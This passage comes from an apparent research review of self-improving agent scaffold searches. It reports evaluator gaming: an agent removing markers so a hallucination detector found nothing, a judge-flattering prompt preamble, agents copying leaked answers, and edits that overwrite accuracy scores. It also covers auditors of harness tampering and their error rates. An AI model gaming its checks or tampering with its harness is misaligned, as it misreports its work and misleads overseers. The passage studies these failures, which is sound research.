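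Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two edits. The second replaced the markers with a structured record of the same information: the tool's name, input and result. A comment in the code describes this as a change of format, and a programmer who didn't know about the detector might well have approved it. Without the markers, the detector found nothing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that the agent had not solved the underlying problem.

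The shortcut won because it scored higher and took only two edits, while the honest route took a series of them. The prompt included an instruction to leave the markers alone, but breaking it did not lower the score, so any rule that reports the top scorer would report agent 114. We can't tell from the edit whether the model meant to defeat the detector or was only tidying the log, but this makes no difference to selection because either would have earned 2.0.

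The distinction between the two lineages is also less clear than the scores suggest. Deleting invented calls from the output removes the text that the detector looks for. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count agent 96 as free of gaming, which seems right because its filter depended on whether a tool had run. But a cruder filter that deleted anything resembling a marker could have earned the same score.

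Hiding the checking code helped somewhat. Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw gaming more often when the agents could read the code, though they give no rates. Hiding it did not prevent the case above, because the agent could still alter the evidence the code relied on.

Defenders of the DGM can fairly reply that the researchers caught it. Sakana AI credits the archive, which records every change in an agent's ancestry and let the developers trace the perfect score to a few lines of code. That is an advantage over systems that keep no such record, but it depends on somebody reading the edits. Here the readers had designed the markers themselves and knew what their absence meant.

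The case also cannot show how often gaming happens. Sakana AI writes that the DGM offered real solutions in many instances and removed the markers "in some cases", but gives no counts. The purpose-built score covered three tasks and used a detector much easier to disable than a hidden test suite. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that the gains in the main experiments carried over to other benchmarks, which gains from a trick aimed at one benchmark would not do.

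### Loops that optimise against a language-model judge

Many tasks have no tests to run. To judge whether an agent gave a good reason for rejecting a contract clause, an evaluator has to read the reason, and that evaluator is usually another language model. Wahi spent several months running loops against such judges in commercial use, mostly on contracts and compliance policies. These loops are narrow searches that edit only the agent's prompt. One model diagnoses the failures, another rewrites the prompt, and the program reruns the test cases and keeps the new prompt if the pass rate has not fallen.

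The clearest case of gaming involved only a change of wording. In the compliance tests, the agent decides whether a clause breaks a policy, quotes the offending text and explains its decision. A judge then compares the explanation with one that a human reviewer wrote. The loop found a prompt that made the agent begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of words the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding problems did not change, which showed that the gain was empty. A check for misconduct would have found nothing, because the new prompt broke no rule and used no forbidden tool.

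Some of the passes behind that jump may have been more deserved than Wahi suggests. In another case, the judge failed an agent that had reached the same conclusion as the human reviewer, because its explanation lacked a standard phrase. If the judge often did this, the original 23.1% was too low, and some of the later passes went to sound explanations that now included the expected phrases. Even so, the score would have been measuring vocabulary both before and after the jump.

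Judges also err in a consistent direction. Wahi describes a code library that had passwords written into it and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive. A judge that consistently overrates code that looks tidy pushes successive edits toward tidiness, because every round rewards a little more of it. Random errors inflate the score of whichever agent wins, but they don't push successive edits in the same direction.

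A search will also optimize for mistakes in the answer key. A bug in the software that imported the reviewers' decisions had labelled some faulty contracts as compliant. When an agent correctly reported that one of them lacked mandatory tax clauses, the judge marked the report wrong, and the loop deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. This raised the agent's score but made it worse at the job. It was not cheating, but it had the same cause as the vocabulary case, since the loop was guided only by the score.

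Wahi also used a loop to tune a judge that rated the quality of codebases from 1 to 5, aiming to bring its ratings closer to human reference ratings. In an early version, one rewrite replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the scoring program could not read, and the program silently recorded every rating as 3. The original judge tended to give 4s and 5s, so a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the loop promoted the broken prompt. Wahi says that only a human audit caught it, although a later tally in the same paper lists the incident among those that automatic checks stopped.

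Better instructions did little to improve the judge. Over four rounds, Wahi tightened the definitions, added caps for known defects and asked for step-by-step verification, but exact agreement with the reference ratings never rose above its starting point of 46.3%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, with no change to the guide, raised agreement from 42.6% in the previous round to 51.9%. On 54 codebases, that is an increase from 23 matches to 28, compared with 25 for the original judge. Each figure comes from one run. Engineers rated only 15 of the codebases, and a model calibrated on those ratings supplied the reference ratings for the other 39. The improvement may be real, but the result needs to be repeated.

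### Gaming at run time and gaming in the design

An agent can game its evaluator during a single task, but an edit can also build the gaming into the scaffold, where it affects every later run and passes to the agent's children. The removed markers and the fixed preamble are both examples of inherited gaming.

Wahi gives an example of run-time gaming from early tests in which the agents had access to files. Their workspaces still held results from previous evaluations, including the expected answers, and some agents copied them. On one contract suite, the agents passed all 47 cases. Without the old results or file access, the same setup passed 68.1%. Across six suites, the reported pass rate was 100% for all the runs with leaked answers and 35.3% to 88.9% for the clean runs.

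A faulty test case exposed the copying. Its expected answer, written by mistake, was to flag the full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest review would produce that answer, so an agent that passed had seen the answer key. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose. The clean figures may slightly understate the agents' skill, because removing file access caused four cases to time out on at least one occasion, when the prompt told the agent to read a file it could no longer open.

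The DGM's invented test logs also arose at run time. It is doubtful that they count as gaming, although Sakana AI presents them as an instance of the DGM hacking its reward function. On SWE-bench, hidden tests grade the submitted code, so a false log cannot earn a point and can only mislead the agent that wrote it. The marker removal, by contrast, did raise a score.

Run-time gaming shows up in the logs of what an agent did, and gaming in the design shows up in the changes to its code. A search can also make run-time gaming more likely through a design edit that doesn't look like gaming. Telling the agent to explore its workspace more thoroughly is ordinary good advice, but on a suite with leaked answers it would raise the score by making copying more likely, and the search would keep the edit. Wahi's automatic checks blocked three prompt edits that told the agent to read files or run commands.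 Nothing suggests these were attempts to cheat, but they could have reopened the route by which the answers leaked.

A design can game the score in more ordinary ways than disabling a detector. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmony Harness* that a coding scaffold may raise its pass rate by relaxing one of its own verification steps. Selection does not always make run-time gaming worse. In a search that graded agents on results they never saw, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, found that run-time gaming fell from 55% to 32% on a separate set of tasks.

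### How often it happens

Individual cases show that a search can select for gaming the score, but Wahi warns against inferring from them how often this happens. Wahi's loops ran for about 50 rounds in total, and the automatic checks intervened 13 times. Six of those interventions reversed edits that had simply lowered the pass rate. No check intervened in the largest run, which used 100 cases. The tests were mostly small, the models all came from one family, and the systems are private, so other researchers cannot rerun them.

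Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, attempted a broader count. They had a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, inspect the code changes from every round in the published records of earlier searches. It looked for harness tampering, their term for edits that compromise how the system runs, scores, records or selects agents, or what it passes to later rounds. Their opening example is a long, mostly harmless change in which two lines overwrite the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0.

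| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round | Findings in the final best agent's ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | 84.6% | 1.12 | not traceable |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |

These rates are far higher than reviews by the DGM's developers would suggest, since the developers found modifications aimed at better coding and no harmful behaviour. Much of the difference comes from how Wang and colleagues define a finding. They count any edit that breaks one of seven obligations, such as keeping accurate records or attributing results to the right agent, whether or not it raised the score. A careless logging change therefore counts, although it is not evaluator gaming. In the Hyperagents runs, 59% of the findings concerned code that turns results into measurements. The agents could not change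 the official evaluator, so many of these findings probably concern the agents' own bookkeeping.

The auditor also makes mistakes. To measure them, Wang and colleagues had a stronger model insert pairs of edits into real code changes, one harmful and one harmless, at the same place and with the same apparent purpose. Luna caught 74.9% of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. These false alarms add up because a round can contain many edits. If Luna flagged each harmless edit independently at that 6.3% rate, a round of ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of being flagged. Ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms than ones built to resemble tampering, and Wang and colleagues checked a sample of the real findings by hand. Still, the percentages are better read as a rough guide to where to look than as a rate of gaming.

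In the DGM and Hyperagents, flagged edits from the first ten rounds were still present in the final best agent 80 to 100 rounds later. Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to audit during the search and not only at the end. The edits' survival does not show that the search favoured them, because descendants also inherit edits that have no effect on the score, and these can survive just as long. Testing whether the search favoured them would require reversing each flagged edit and scoring the agent again with an evaluator that the edit could not affect.

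## The view that selection works on mostly undirected edits

A search can raise the score even if its editor cannot predict which edits will help. If some edits help and others hurt, and the search builds on the agents that did well, the helpful edits accumulate. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell described discovery in general this way, as "blind variation and selective retention". In this view, agent search works largely the same way.

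On this view, an edit can be sensible and useful but still undirected, if the failure that prompted it had no influence on which tasks it fixed. A directed edit is more likely to fix the failure that prompted it than the agent's other failures. Biologists once had the same question about mutations in bacteria, and in 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed that these mutations arise independently of the conditions that select them.

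### Whether edits repair the failure that prompted them

Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, ran a similar test on the DGM, whose developers published its logs. In most rounds the DGM draws the task for its diagnosis step at random from the parent's failures. (In some SWE-bench rounds it assigns a goal written by its designers instead, and the test leaves those out.) Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the parent's failures, $e$ the one the editor saw, and $Y(t)$ equal 1 if the child solves task $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The directedness of one edit is

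$$d = Y(e) - \bar{Y}(\mathcal{F}\setminus\{e\})$$

which compares the child's result on the failure shown with its average result on the parent's other failures. The random draw makes this comparison fair. Suppose a child solves 3 of the 30 tasks that its parent failed. If the failure shown had no influence on the edit, it had a 3 in 30 chance of being among those three, however hard the tasks were. Adding up these chances over all the edits gives the number of repairs that an undirected editor would make by luck.

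The logs cover six runs: the full DGM, the version in which the original agent makes every edit, and the version without an archive, each on SWE-bench and on Polyglot. In 145 edits, the child agent worked and attempted the task that had prompted the edit. It solved that task in 12 cases, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The children solved 8.3% of the failures that prompted their edits and 11.6% of their parents' other failures. The 95% interval for the first rate minus the second is −8.2 to 2.0 percentage points. In the main SWE-bench run, none of 23 edits fixed the failure that prompted it.

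The sample was small, so the test could easily have missed an advantage of one or two points, but it probably would have detected a large one. Rong He estimates that it had a 72% chance of detecting a true advantage of 6 points and a 96% chance of detecting one of 10 points, which would roughly double the repair rate. Polyglot edits also did not help with other failures in the same language noticeably more than with randomly chosen failures, as they might have if they were aimed at something broader than a single task, such as the language's build tools.

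This is partly by design, since the DGM's diagnosis prompt calls for general improvements and the agent that writes the code is never given the failed task. Early in the main SWE-bench run, the diagnosing model proposed the same change for three failures, which came from two software projects and two parent agents. The change was to let the agent edit a range of lines without rewriting the whole file, which would help with almost any task. Directedness is zero whether an edit helps every task equally or helps none, so the test cannot show that the DGM's edits were useless.

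Searches that edit only prompts provide similar evidence. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet revise a prompt after seeing its results on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators. In some runs they replaced the correct answers with wrong ones, and accuracy on the test questions did not fall significantly. They think the revisions mostly gave general advice, such as to reason step by step or to avoid answering "unknown". This fits El and colleagues' earlier finding that a meta-agent did as well without seeing its own previous attempts.

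The feedback still had some value, since revisions based on results beat a plain request for a better prompt on the puzzles and the arithmetic. Leaving out all answers, right or wrong, lowered scores on the puzzles. Melcer and colleagues also ran only five trials of each setup in which they tested new prompts before keeping them, too few to detect most differences.

### What an average edit does to the score

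Undirected edits could still support the engineering view if most of them improved the agent. But in the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit fixed about 7 of the 58 tasks that parent and child both attempted, and broke about 6. The average child scored 1.1 points above its parent. When the original agent made every edit, the average child scored 0.7 points below its parent.

The version without an archive best shows what edits do without selection, because every working child replaced its parent whatever its score. It started at 20% and never rose above 23.3% in 80 rounds. Rong He calculates that this is hard to reconcile with an average gain of more than about half a point per working edit. Smaller gains are still possible and could matter, since 0.4 points from each of about 25 working edits would add up to 10 points, a third of the full DGM's gain.

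### Picking the best of many

Each DGM agent ran its benchmark tasks once, so every score includes some luck. To estimate how much, Rong He assumes that the edits in the run without an archive had no real effect. The standard deviation of the score changes from parent to child in that run, 3.3 points, would then be entirely noise. Each change is the difference between two noisy scores, so the noise in one score would have a standard deviation of 3.3 divided by $\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.3 points.

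*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much this noise inflates the measured gain of the best of $K$ candidates. For candidates scored on fresh tasks, it is

$$\text{overstatement} = (1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the average value of the highest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Animal breeders use the same quantity $h^2$, heritability, to predict how much of a prize animal's advantage its offspring will inherit.

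If 40 agents, about as many as the DGM produced on SWE-bench, were equally good, the differences in their scores would all be noise, so $h^2$ would be 0. With $\sigma$ at 2.3 and $\kappa_{40}$ at about 2.16, the top scorer would look about 5 points better than it is. The DGM's best agent gained 30 points, so luck in the scoring accounts for only a small part of the rise.

Now suppose the edits have real effects that average out to zero. After subtracting the noise, Rong He puts the standard deviation of the real effects in the main run at about 6.4 points. Together with noise of 2.3 points, this gives a $\sigma$ of 6.8 and an $h^2$ of about 0.89. The best of 40 children of one parent would look nearly 15 points better than the parent, and about 13 of those points would be real.

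The gain grows if the search works in generations, because a child starts with its parent's real improvements. If the search divides 39 children into three generations of 13 and uses the best child of each generation as the parent of the next, each generation adds about 10 real points, for a total of about 30, even though the average edit does nothing. This calculation overestimates the gain, because it assumes the search always picks the best child and ignores the shrinking number of tasks left to fix, but it shows why inheriting real improvements matters much more than getting a lucky score.

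*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a search that kept the better of two edited scaffolds in each round. Three winners scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when selected, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when retested. In another run, one unusually lucky score caused the search to reject the next eight candidates, although all of their scores were within noise of it. The researchers now retest every winner before comparing anything with it.

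Requiring an edit to beat its parent does not remove the problem. If an edit lowers the true score by 2.3 points and the noise is also 2.3 points, the edit will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. The formula in *The Winner's Curse* gives an average noise of 3.5 points in those cases, so the search records an average gain of about 1.2 points for a harmful edit.

### Simulating a search with edits of zero average effect

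Rong He simulated the three SWE-bench runs in full, 2,000 times each. The simulation gave every edit a random effect that averaged zero, with the spread measured in that run, reduced as the agent's score rose. Edits produced broken agents as often as in the real run. The rules for admitting agents and choosing parents followed the DGM's code.

| Version | Average change per edit, in points (standard deviation) | Simulated best score, median (middle 90% of runs) | Actual best score |
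|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | +1.1 (7.2) | 51% (37–65) | 50% |
| Original agent makes every edit | −0.7 (6.9) | 44% (31–59) | 39% |
| No archive | +0.1 (3.3) | 24% (23–27) | 23% |

Selection among edits that help and hurt equally often would be enough to produce the DGM's results, so they do not require an editor that knows what to fix. The results do not rule out a better editor either, and Rong He claims only that the mechanism is sufficient. The simulation took its spread of effects from the same runs it then reproduced, so the match was not an independent prediction. The simulated outcomes also vary so widely that any gain from 17 to 45 points would have fitted the full DGM.

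The match for the version without an archive is the least informative. Its simulation assumed that all the observed variation was noise and set the real spread of the edits' effects to zero, so the simulated score could hardly move. The same language model wrote the edits in all three runs, so it is unclear why they would have large real effects in two runs and none in the third.

Many edits can be real improvements even if the average effect is zero. With a standard deviation of 6.4 points, about one edit in six would improve the agent by more than 6.4 points, before any reduction for the agent's current score. The line-editing tool could be one of those edits. The simulated agents do get better, as the engineering view claims, but the simulation does not assume that the editor can tell a good edit from a bad one before the test.

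### Selection for designs that are easy to edit

Zhang and colleagues attributed the full DGM's lead over the fixed-editor version to agents becoming better at improving themselves, but Rong He found no sign that higher-scoring parents made better edits. The relation between a parent's score and the gain from its edits was slightly negative, with an interval that just included zero.

The clearer difference was in viability. Rong He reports 49% on SWE-bench with self-editing and 33% with the fixed editor, close to the DGM paper's figures. Between the first and second halves of the run, viability rose from 43% to 55% with self-editing and fell from 42% to 23% with the fixed editor. On Polyglot, overall viability was 75% with self-editing and 23% with the fixed editor.

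A search might favor designs that are easy to edit, even though no one intended this and no benchmark task measures it. An agent whose code breaks easily when it edits itself leaves few working children, so its design tends to die out, while a design that the agent can change safely leaves more descendants. Biologists call the corresponding effect mutational robustness.

Another explanation, from the engineering view, is that later agents are more careful programmers. Or the original agent's habit of overwriting whole files may work less well as later edits make the files longer. Having late agents edit early designs, and early agents edit late ones, would help separate these explanations. Either way, a search that starts with 43% of attempts producing working candidates can raise that rate by a factor of at most about 2.3.

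### When feedback does direct the edits

In the DGM, the agent that writes the code never sees the failure. Rong He ran two further studies in which the model making the edits does see it, and its edits were directed. In the first study, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 180 reasoning questions while following short written instructions. It then received one question it had got wrong, along with its response and the correct answer, and rewrote the instructions. When it started from a sound three-line version, 14 of 27 rewrites fixed the failure shown, compared with 7.6 expected by chance.

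These rewrites lowered the agent's score by an average of 19 points from 79.4%. The average rewrite fixed about 10 of the 37 failures and broke about 44 of the 143 correct answers. In more than half of the broken answers, the model ran out of space before it reached an answer or gave the answer in a format that the scoring program rejected, often after a rewrite had changed the line that told it to be brief and end with "Answer:". More lenient scoring recovered about half of the loss.

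Rewrites did better when there was a definite fault to find. Rong He added three bad rules to the instructions, such as one to round every arithmetic result to the nearest ten, which cut the score to 53.3%. Correcting one rule could repair many failures, so 21 of the 28 rewrites that followed raised the score. The average gain across all 28 was 5.4 points.

The editor still misread some of the evidence. Another planted rule said to write counts in words, and the scoring program then marked "five" wrong because it expected "5". In 6 of 12 such cases, the editor wrongly concluded that the agent had failed to follow the rule. None of the 12 rewrites fixed the fault, and two stated the rule more firmly.

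For the second study, Rong He wrote the analysis plan before collecting the data, prevented the editor from changing the answer format, and measured gains on held-out questions. The editor saw either the failure it was supposed to repair or a different failure from the same category. Qwen3-4B repaired the target failure 20 points more often when it saw that failure than when it saw the other one. For Phi-4-mini, another small model, the difference was 7 points and not significant.

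A third agent wrote short programs to look things up in a shop's database. For this agent, a different failure of the same kind was as useful as the target failure, because failures of the same kind shared a cause, such as comparing dollars with cents. A failure of a different kind helped much less. Feedback therefore guided the edits here, even though the directedness measure was near zero.

Across eight rounds of editing, the searches gained 13 to 15 points on held-out questions when the instructions contained the planted rounding rule, but scores changed by only −0.3 to +0.6 points when the instructions were sound. This suggests that edits help mainly when many failures share a cause that the editor can reach. In the main SWE-bench run of the DGM, about 17% of failures showed a visible symptom of a scaffold problem, such as an empty submission. Others may have had scaffold causes without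 a visible symptom. The studies used small models and partly artificial faults, so they provide little evidence of how often a stronger editor would find the causes in a real codebase.

Larger models show a similar contrast. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared scaffold search with simply making several attempts at each task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, three models solved an average of 67.6% in one attempt with the original scaffold and 69.7% with the edited one. When a task counted as solved if any of five attempts passed its tests, the original scaffold reached 82.0% and scaffold search 79.0%. The extra attempts were worth far more than the edits. (An agent in ordinary use would not have the tests to tell it which attempt had succeeded.)

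The edits helped much more in unfamiliar video games that gave the agent constant feedback. On ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must work out the rules of each game by playing it, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could edit its scaffold during the game. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote tools for the situation they were in, including one that compares successive screens. Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench offers less room for this because a command shell and a simple prompt are enough for most of the tasks a model can solve.

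Training may also produce editors that use feedback better. *Harness-R1* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model trained to edit scaffolds in response to an agent's failures. The model reached 53.6%, while GLM-5.2, a much larger model, reached 48.8% in the same role. The system reruns the agent to check whether an edit helped and keeps only the edits that pass, so selection may account for part of the result.

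### Fixes for failures that never happened

An editor can also respond to a failure that is not in the evidence. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models by giving them the logs of a simple board game and asking which guards to add to the agent's scaffold, where a guard is code that repairs or blocks a bad move. One guard on offer blocked "special-rule violations", which the game could not produce. The models added this guard in all 60 runs when the researchers inserted a real violation by hand, and never added it when every move was legal and nothing stood out.

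In another version every move was legal, but in a few of the games a square happened to come up more than once. The models added the guard in 15 of 60 runs and justified it by citing moves that the log marked as legal. Some real board games have rules about repetition, and the models seem to have assumed that this one did too. They never added the guard in response to three other patterns that have no counterpart in board games. They also never added it for the repeated square when the prompt either stated that the list of rules was complete or no longer described the games as failures. One model, GLM-5.1, produced 11 of the 15 cases, so editors evidently differ a lot in how often they add the guard.

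A guard against an impossible move does not change the score, so selection on score does not favor removing it. Wang and colleagues ran a loop that accepted any edit that did not lower the score, and it never deleted a guard. The useless guard was present in 1 of 60 runs after the first round and in 11 after the fourth. When the loop required a higher score, the guard still entered two runs as part of an edit that also contained useful repairs. It never entered when the loop accepted a guard only if the model could point to a real failure that the guard fixed.

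The ban on deletions makes this loop harsher than most searches. In a separate test, the models removed the guard 88% of the time when given only a second look at it. The search in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* takes a simpler precaution: it evaluates an edit only after there is evidence that the new code ran at least once.

### Predicting an edit's value before it runs

If the effects of edits were completely random, nobody could tell good edits from bad ones without testing them. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) tried to predict which edits were good with a simple linear model. In each run, they first tested 96 edits on 16 coding tasks. They then fitted the model to predict an edited agent's score from its parent's score and eight numbers that summarise the text of the edit. At each later step of the search, the language model proposed eight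 edits and the program tested only the one with the highest predicted score.

The predictions were only slightly better than chance. Their rank correlation with the measured scores was between 0.18 and 0.34, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ranking. Some of the weakness probably comes from noise in the measured scores, which are based on only 16 tasks.

Even a weak prediction helped the search. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, the search returned an agent that solved 87.0% of held-out problems, against 84.2% when the formula used only the parent's score, a difference of 2.8 points (95% interval 0.7 to 5.0). The advantage over the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method of choosing parents was 1.9 points, with an interval that includes zero, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the two methods were practically tied, at 86.6% and 86.5%. All the methods used the same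 number of test runs, with the formula's 96 preliminary tests counted in the total. These results suggest that the text of an edit contains some information about its value, but far too little to replace testing.

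## Whether selected designs hold up on new tasks, models and repeat runs

The best agent from a search got its score on one set of tasks, with one model, in one run. It is robust if its advantage over the starting design remains when those conditions change. Researchers can test this by putting a new language model in the same scaffold, or by running the agent on held-out questions from the same benchmark or on a different benchmark. They can also score the same agent again or repeat the whole search.

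Selected designs should hold up on new tasks, new models and repeat runs if the search selected for skill, but not if it selected for luck. Gaming is harder to tell apart from skill, because a trick that fools an evaluator works just as well on a repeat run, and often with another model too.

| View | New model | New tasks | Repeated run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search finds better engineering | Most of the gain remains, unless the new model already does what the scaffold supplies | Most of the gain remains | Scores hold, and separate searches end at similar levels |
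| Search finds whatever the score counts | A trick aimed at the evaluator still works | The gain disappears, unless the new tasks share the fault | The trick works again |
| Selection works on mostly undirected edits | Part of the gain remains, since the edits only had to help one model | Part of the gain remains, since the edits only had to help on the search tasks | The winner's score drops somewhat, and separate searches may end far apart |

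### A new model in the same scaffold

The early evidence comes from Meta Agent Search. In 2024, Hu and colleagues ran three agents they had developed with GPT-3.5 on other models. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits that line of work with agents that transfer across tasks and models. AFlow's developers got a much poorer result from Meta Agent Search, but they reran the search with a different model, so they tested the method and not the original designs.

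Zhang and colleagues did the same kind of test with the DGM's best agents, and Liu and colleagues did it with their own system, the Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM). The MGM extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine by basing some edits on comparing either one agent's attempts at two tasks or two agents' attempts at the same task.

| Search | Gain with the original model | New model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
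|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM on SWE-bench | 30.0 points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| DGM on SWE-bench | 30.0 points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| DGM on Polyglot | 16.5 points (o3-mini) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| DGM on Polyglot | 16.5 points (o3-mini) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| MGM on SWE-bench | 10.0 points (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 66.7% |
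| MGM on SWE-bench | 10.0 points (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |

The SWE-bench results favour the engineering view. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the DGM's scaffold scored 40.5 points higher than the starting scaffold, a larger gain than with the older Claude model used in the search. The newer Claude did no better than the older one in the starting scaffold, which suggests that the scaffold was limiting both models, perhaps because its file editor was crude. The MGM's scaffold also gained more with both DeepSeek models than with Qwen.

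Almost none of the improvement on Polyglot carried over to other models. Zhang and colleagues also cite these results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but the gains of 1.3 and 1.2 points each amount to about three extra tasks out of 225, which is well within chance. Both Claude models scored higher in the starting scaffold than o3-mini did in the evolved one, so the search probably supplied something that o3-mini lacked and the Claude models already had.

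All the SWE-bench tests in the table changed the model but kept the tasks that had guided the search, so a scaffold fitted to those particular tasks would still have passed.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, conclude from other researchers' comparisons that a scaffold tuned for one model often underperforms with another. Developers replace models often, so this affects the cost of search as well as how to interpret its results. *DarwinX* (2026), which describes another evolutionary search over scaffolds, identifies the need for an experiment measuring how much of a scaffold survives a change of model and how many rounds of new selection it then needs. The results would show whether developers must pay for a search only once or again with every new model.

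### Updating a scaffold and benefiting from it

The gain from a scaffold depends partly on the model that uses it. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied the model that edits the scaffold independently of the model that does the tasks, to separate their effects. The agent worked through a stream of tasks, and after each batch the editing model revised the agent's skills (and, on one benchmark, its prompts and memory). Each task was scored before the editing model saw the result, so an edit could not raise the score on the task that prompted it.

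Let $\Delta(f,e)$ be the rise in pass rate when model $f$ does the tasks and model $e$ edits. Lin and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{updating}(e) = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\Delta(f,e), \qquad \mathrm{benefit}(f) = \max_{e \in E}\Delta(f,e)$$

where $F$ is a fixed set of three task-solving models and $E$ a fixed set of three editors. Taking the maximum makes the benefit figures slightly generous.

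The choice of editor made little difference. The best and worst of seven editors differed by at most 3.1 points on each of three benchmarks. On SkillsBench, which tests whether agents can use packaged instructions for varied jobs, the smallest editor, Qwen3.5-9B, produced an average gain of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. In one SkillsBench task, an Opus agent failed because it left out a step that filters events. Both editors wrote instructions that included the step, and the agent then solved the task, so even the small model could make a targeted repair.

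The benefit varied far more with the model doing the tasks.

| Model doing the tasks | SWE-bench pass rate before edits | Gain in points | SkillsBench runs in which it loaded a skill | Of those, runs in which it followed the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 79% | 60% |
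| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 96% | 76% |

Lin and colleagues argue that the strongest models gained little because they had little room to improve, and the weakest because they failed to use what the editor wrote. Qwen3-32B seldom loaded a skill, and when it did, it drifted from the instructions as the task went on. A language model judged whether agents followed the skills, so the percentages for this are approximate. The pattern is less clear on SkillsBench itself, where Haiku gained the most (15.1 points) and Qwen3-235B the least (1.1).

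When a scaffold fails to transfer to a new model, the cause is ambiguous. The scaffold may have fitted the old model's quirks, it may be sound but too hard for the new model to follow, or the new model may not need it. Difficulty following the scaffold should matter less for the DGM, because some of its edits, such as the retry after an empty submission, run automatically.

### New tasks

Zhang and colleagues also tested each of the DGM's best agents on the benchmark that its search had not used. The agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent and 30.7% for the agent from the Polyglot search. Transfer was much weaker in the other direction. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent and 50.0% for the agent from the SWE-bench search.

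Designs selected on Polyglot may transfer less well because most of its tasks ask for a solution written from scratch in one file, rather than a change to an existing project. Precise editing and repeated attempts help with both kinds of work, but a search on Polyglot gains little from keeping changes to the agent that help it navigate a large project. If so, a search on harder and more varied tasks should find skills that transfer better.

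A change of model may also explain the asymmetry. The starting scores of 14.2% and 20.0% match those of o3-mini on Polyglot and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench, so each agent apparently changed models as well as tasks. The Polyglot agent had barely improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score even on Polyglot, so its weak result on SWE-bench may be due as much to the model as to the tasks. The SWE-bench agent's result is stronger evidence of transfer because its gain persisted after both changes.

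Zhang and colleagues also ran a search on only the Python tasks in Polyglot. The resulting agent did about as well in the other languages as the agent from the full search, and far better than the starting agent.

Liu and colleagues found that a large gain on the search benchmark can bring almost no gain on others, and that transfer can depend on the search method. They developed scaffolds on 60 Polyglot tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then ran them unchanged on parts of two harder benchmarks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's scaffold gained 27.1 points on Polyglot, but lost 3.4 on SWE-bench Pro and gained only 1.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The MGM's scaffold gained 42.4 points on Polyglot, 10.0 on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual. These subsets are small. If the SWE-bench Pro subset had 60 tasks, like those in the main experiments, the 3.4-point loss was two tasks and the 10.0-point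 gain was six.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, asked where such gains come from. They ran three published search methods with 11 models on four benchmarks, in 25 combinations, and discarded four gains that could have been chance. For each of the other 21 they built two control agents. One was the starting scaffold with as much computation as the evolved one used, for example ten attempts and a majority vote. The other was the evolved scaffold without its shortcuts, which an AI agent identified and a person checked. Writing $S$ for the score on the search set, $H_0$ for the starting scaffold and $\hat H$ for the evolved one, the gain splits into three parts:

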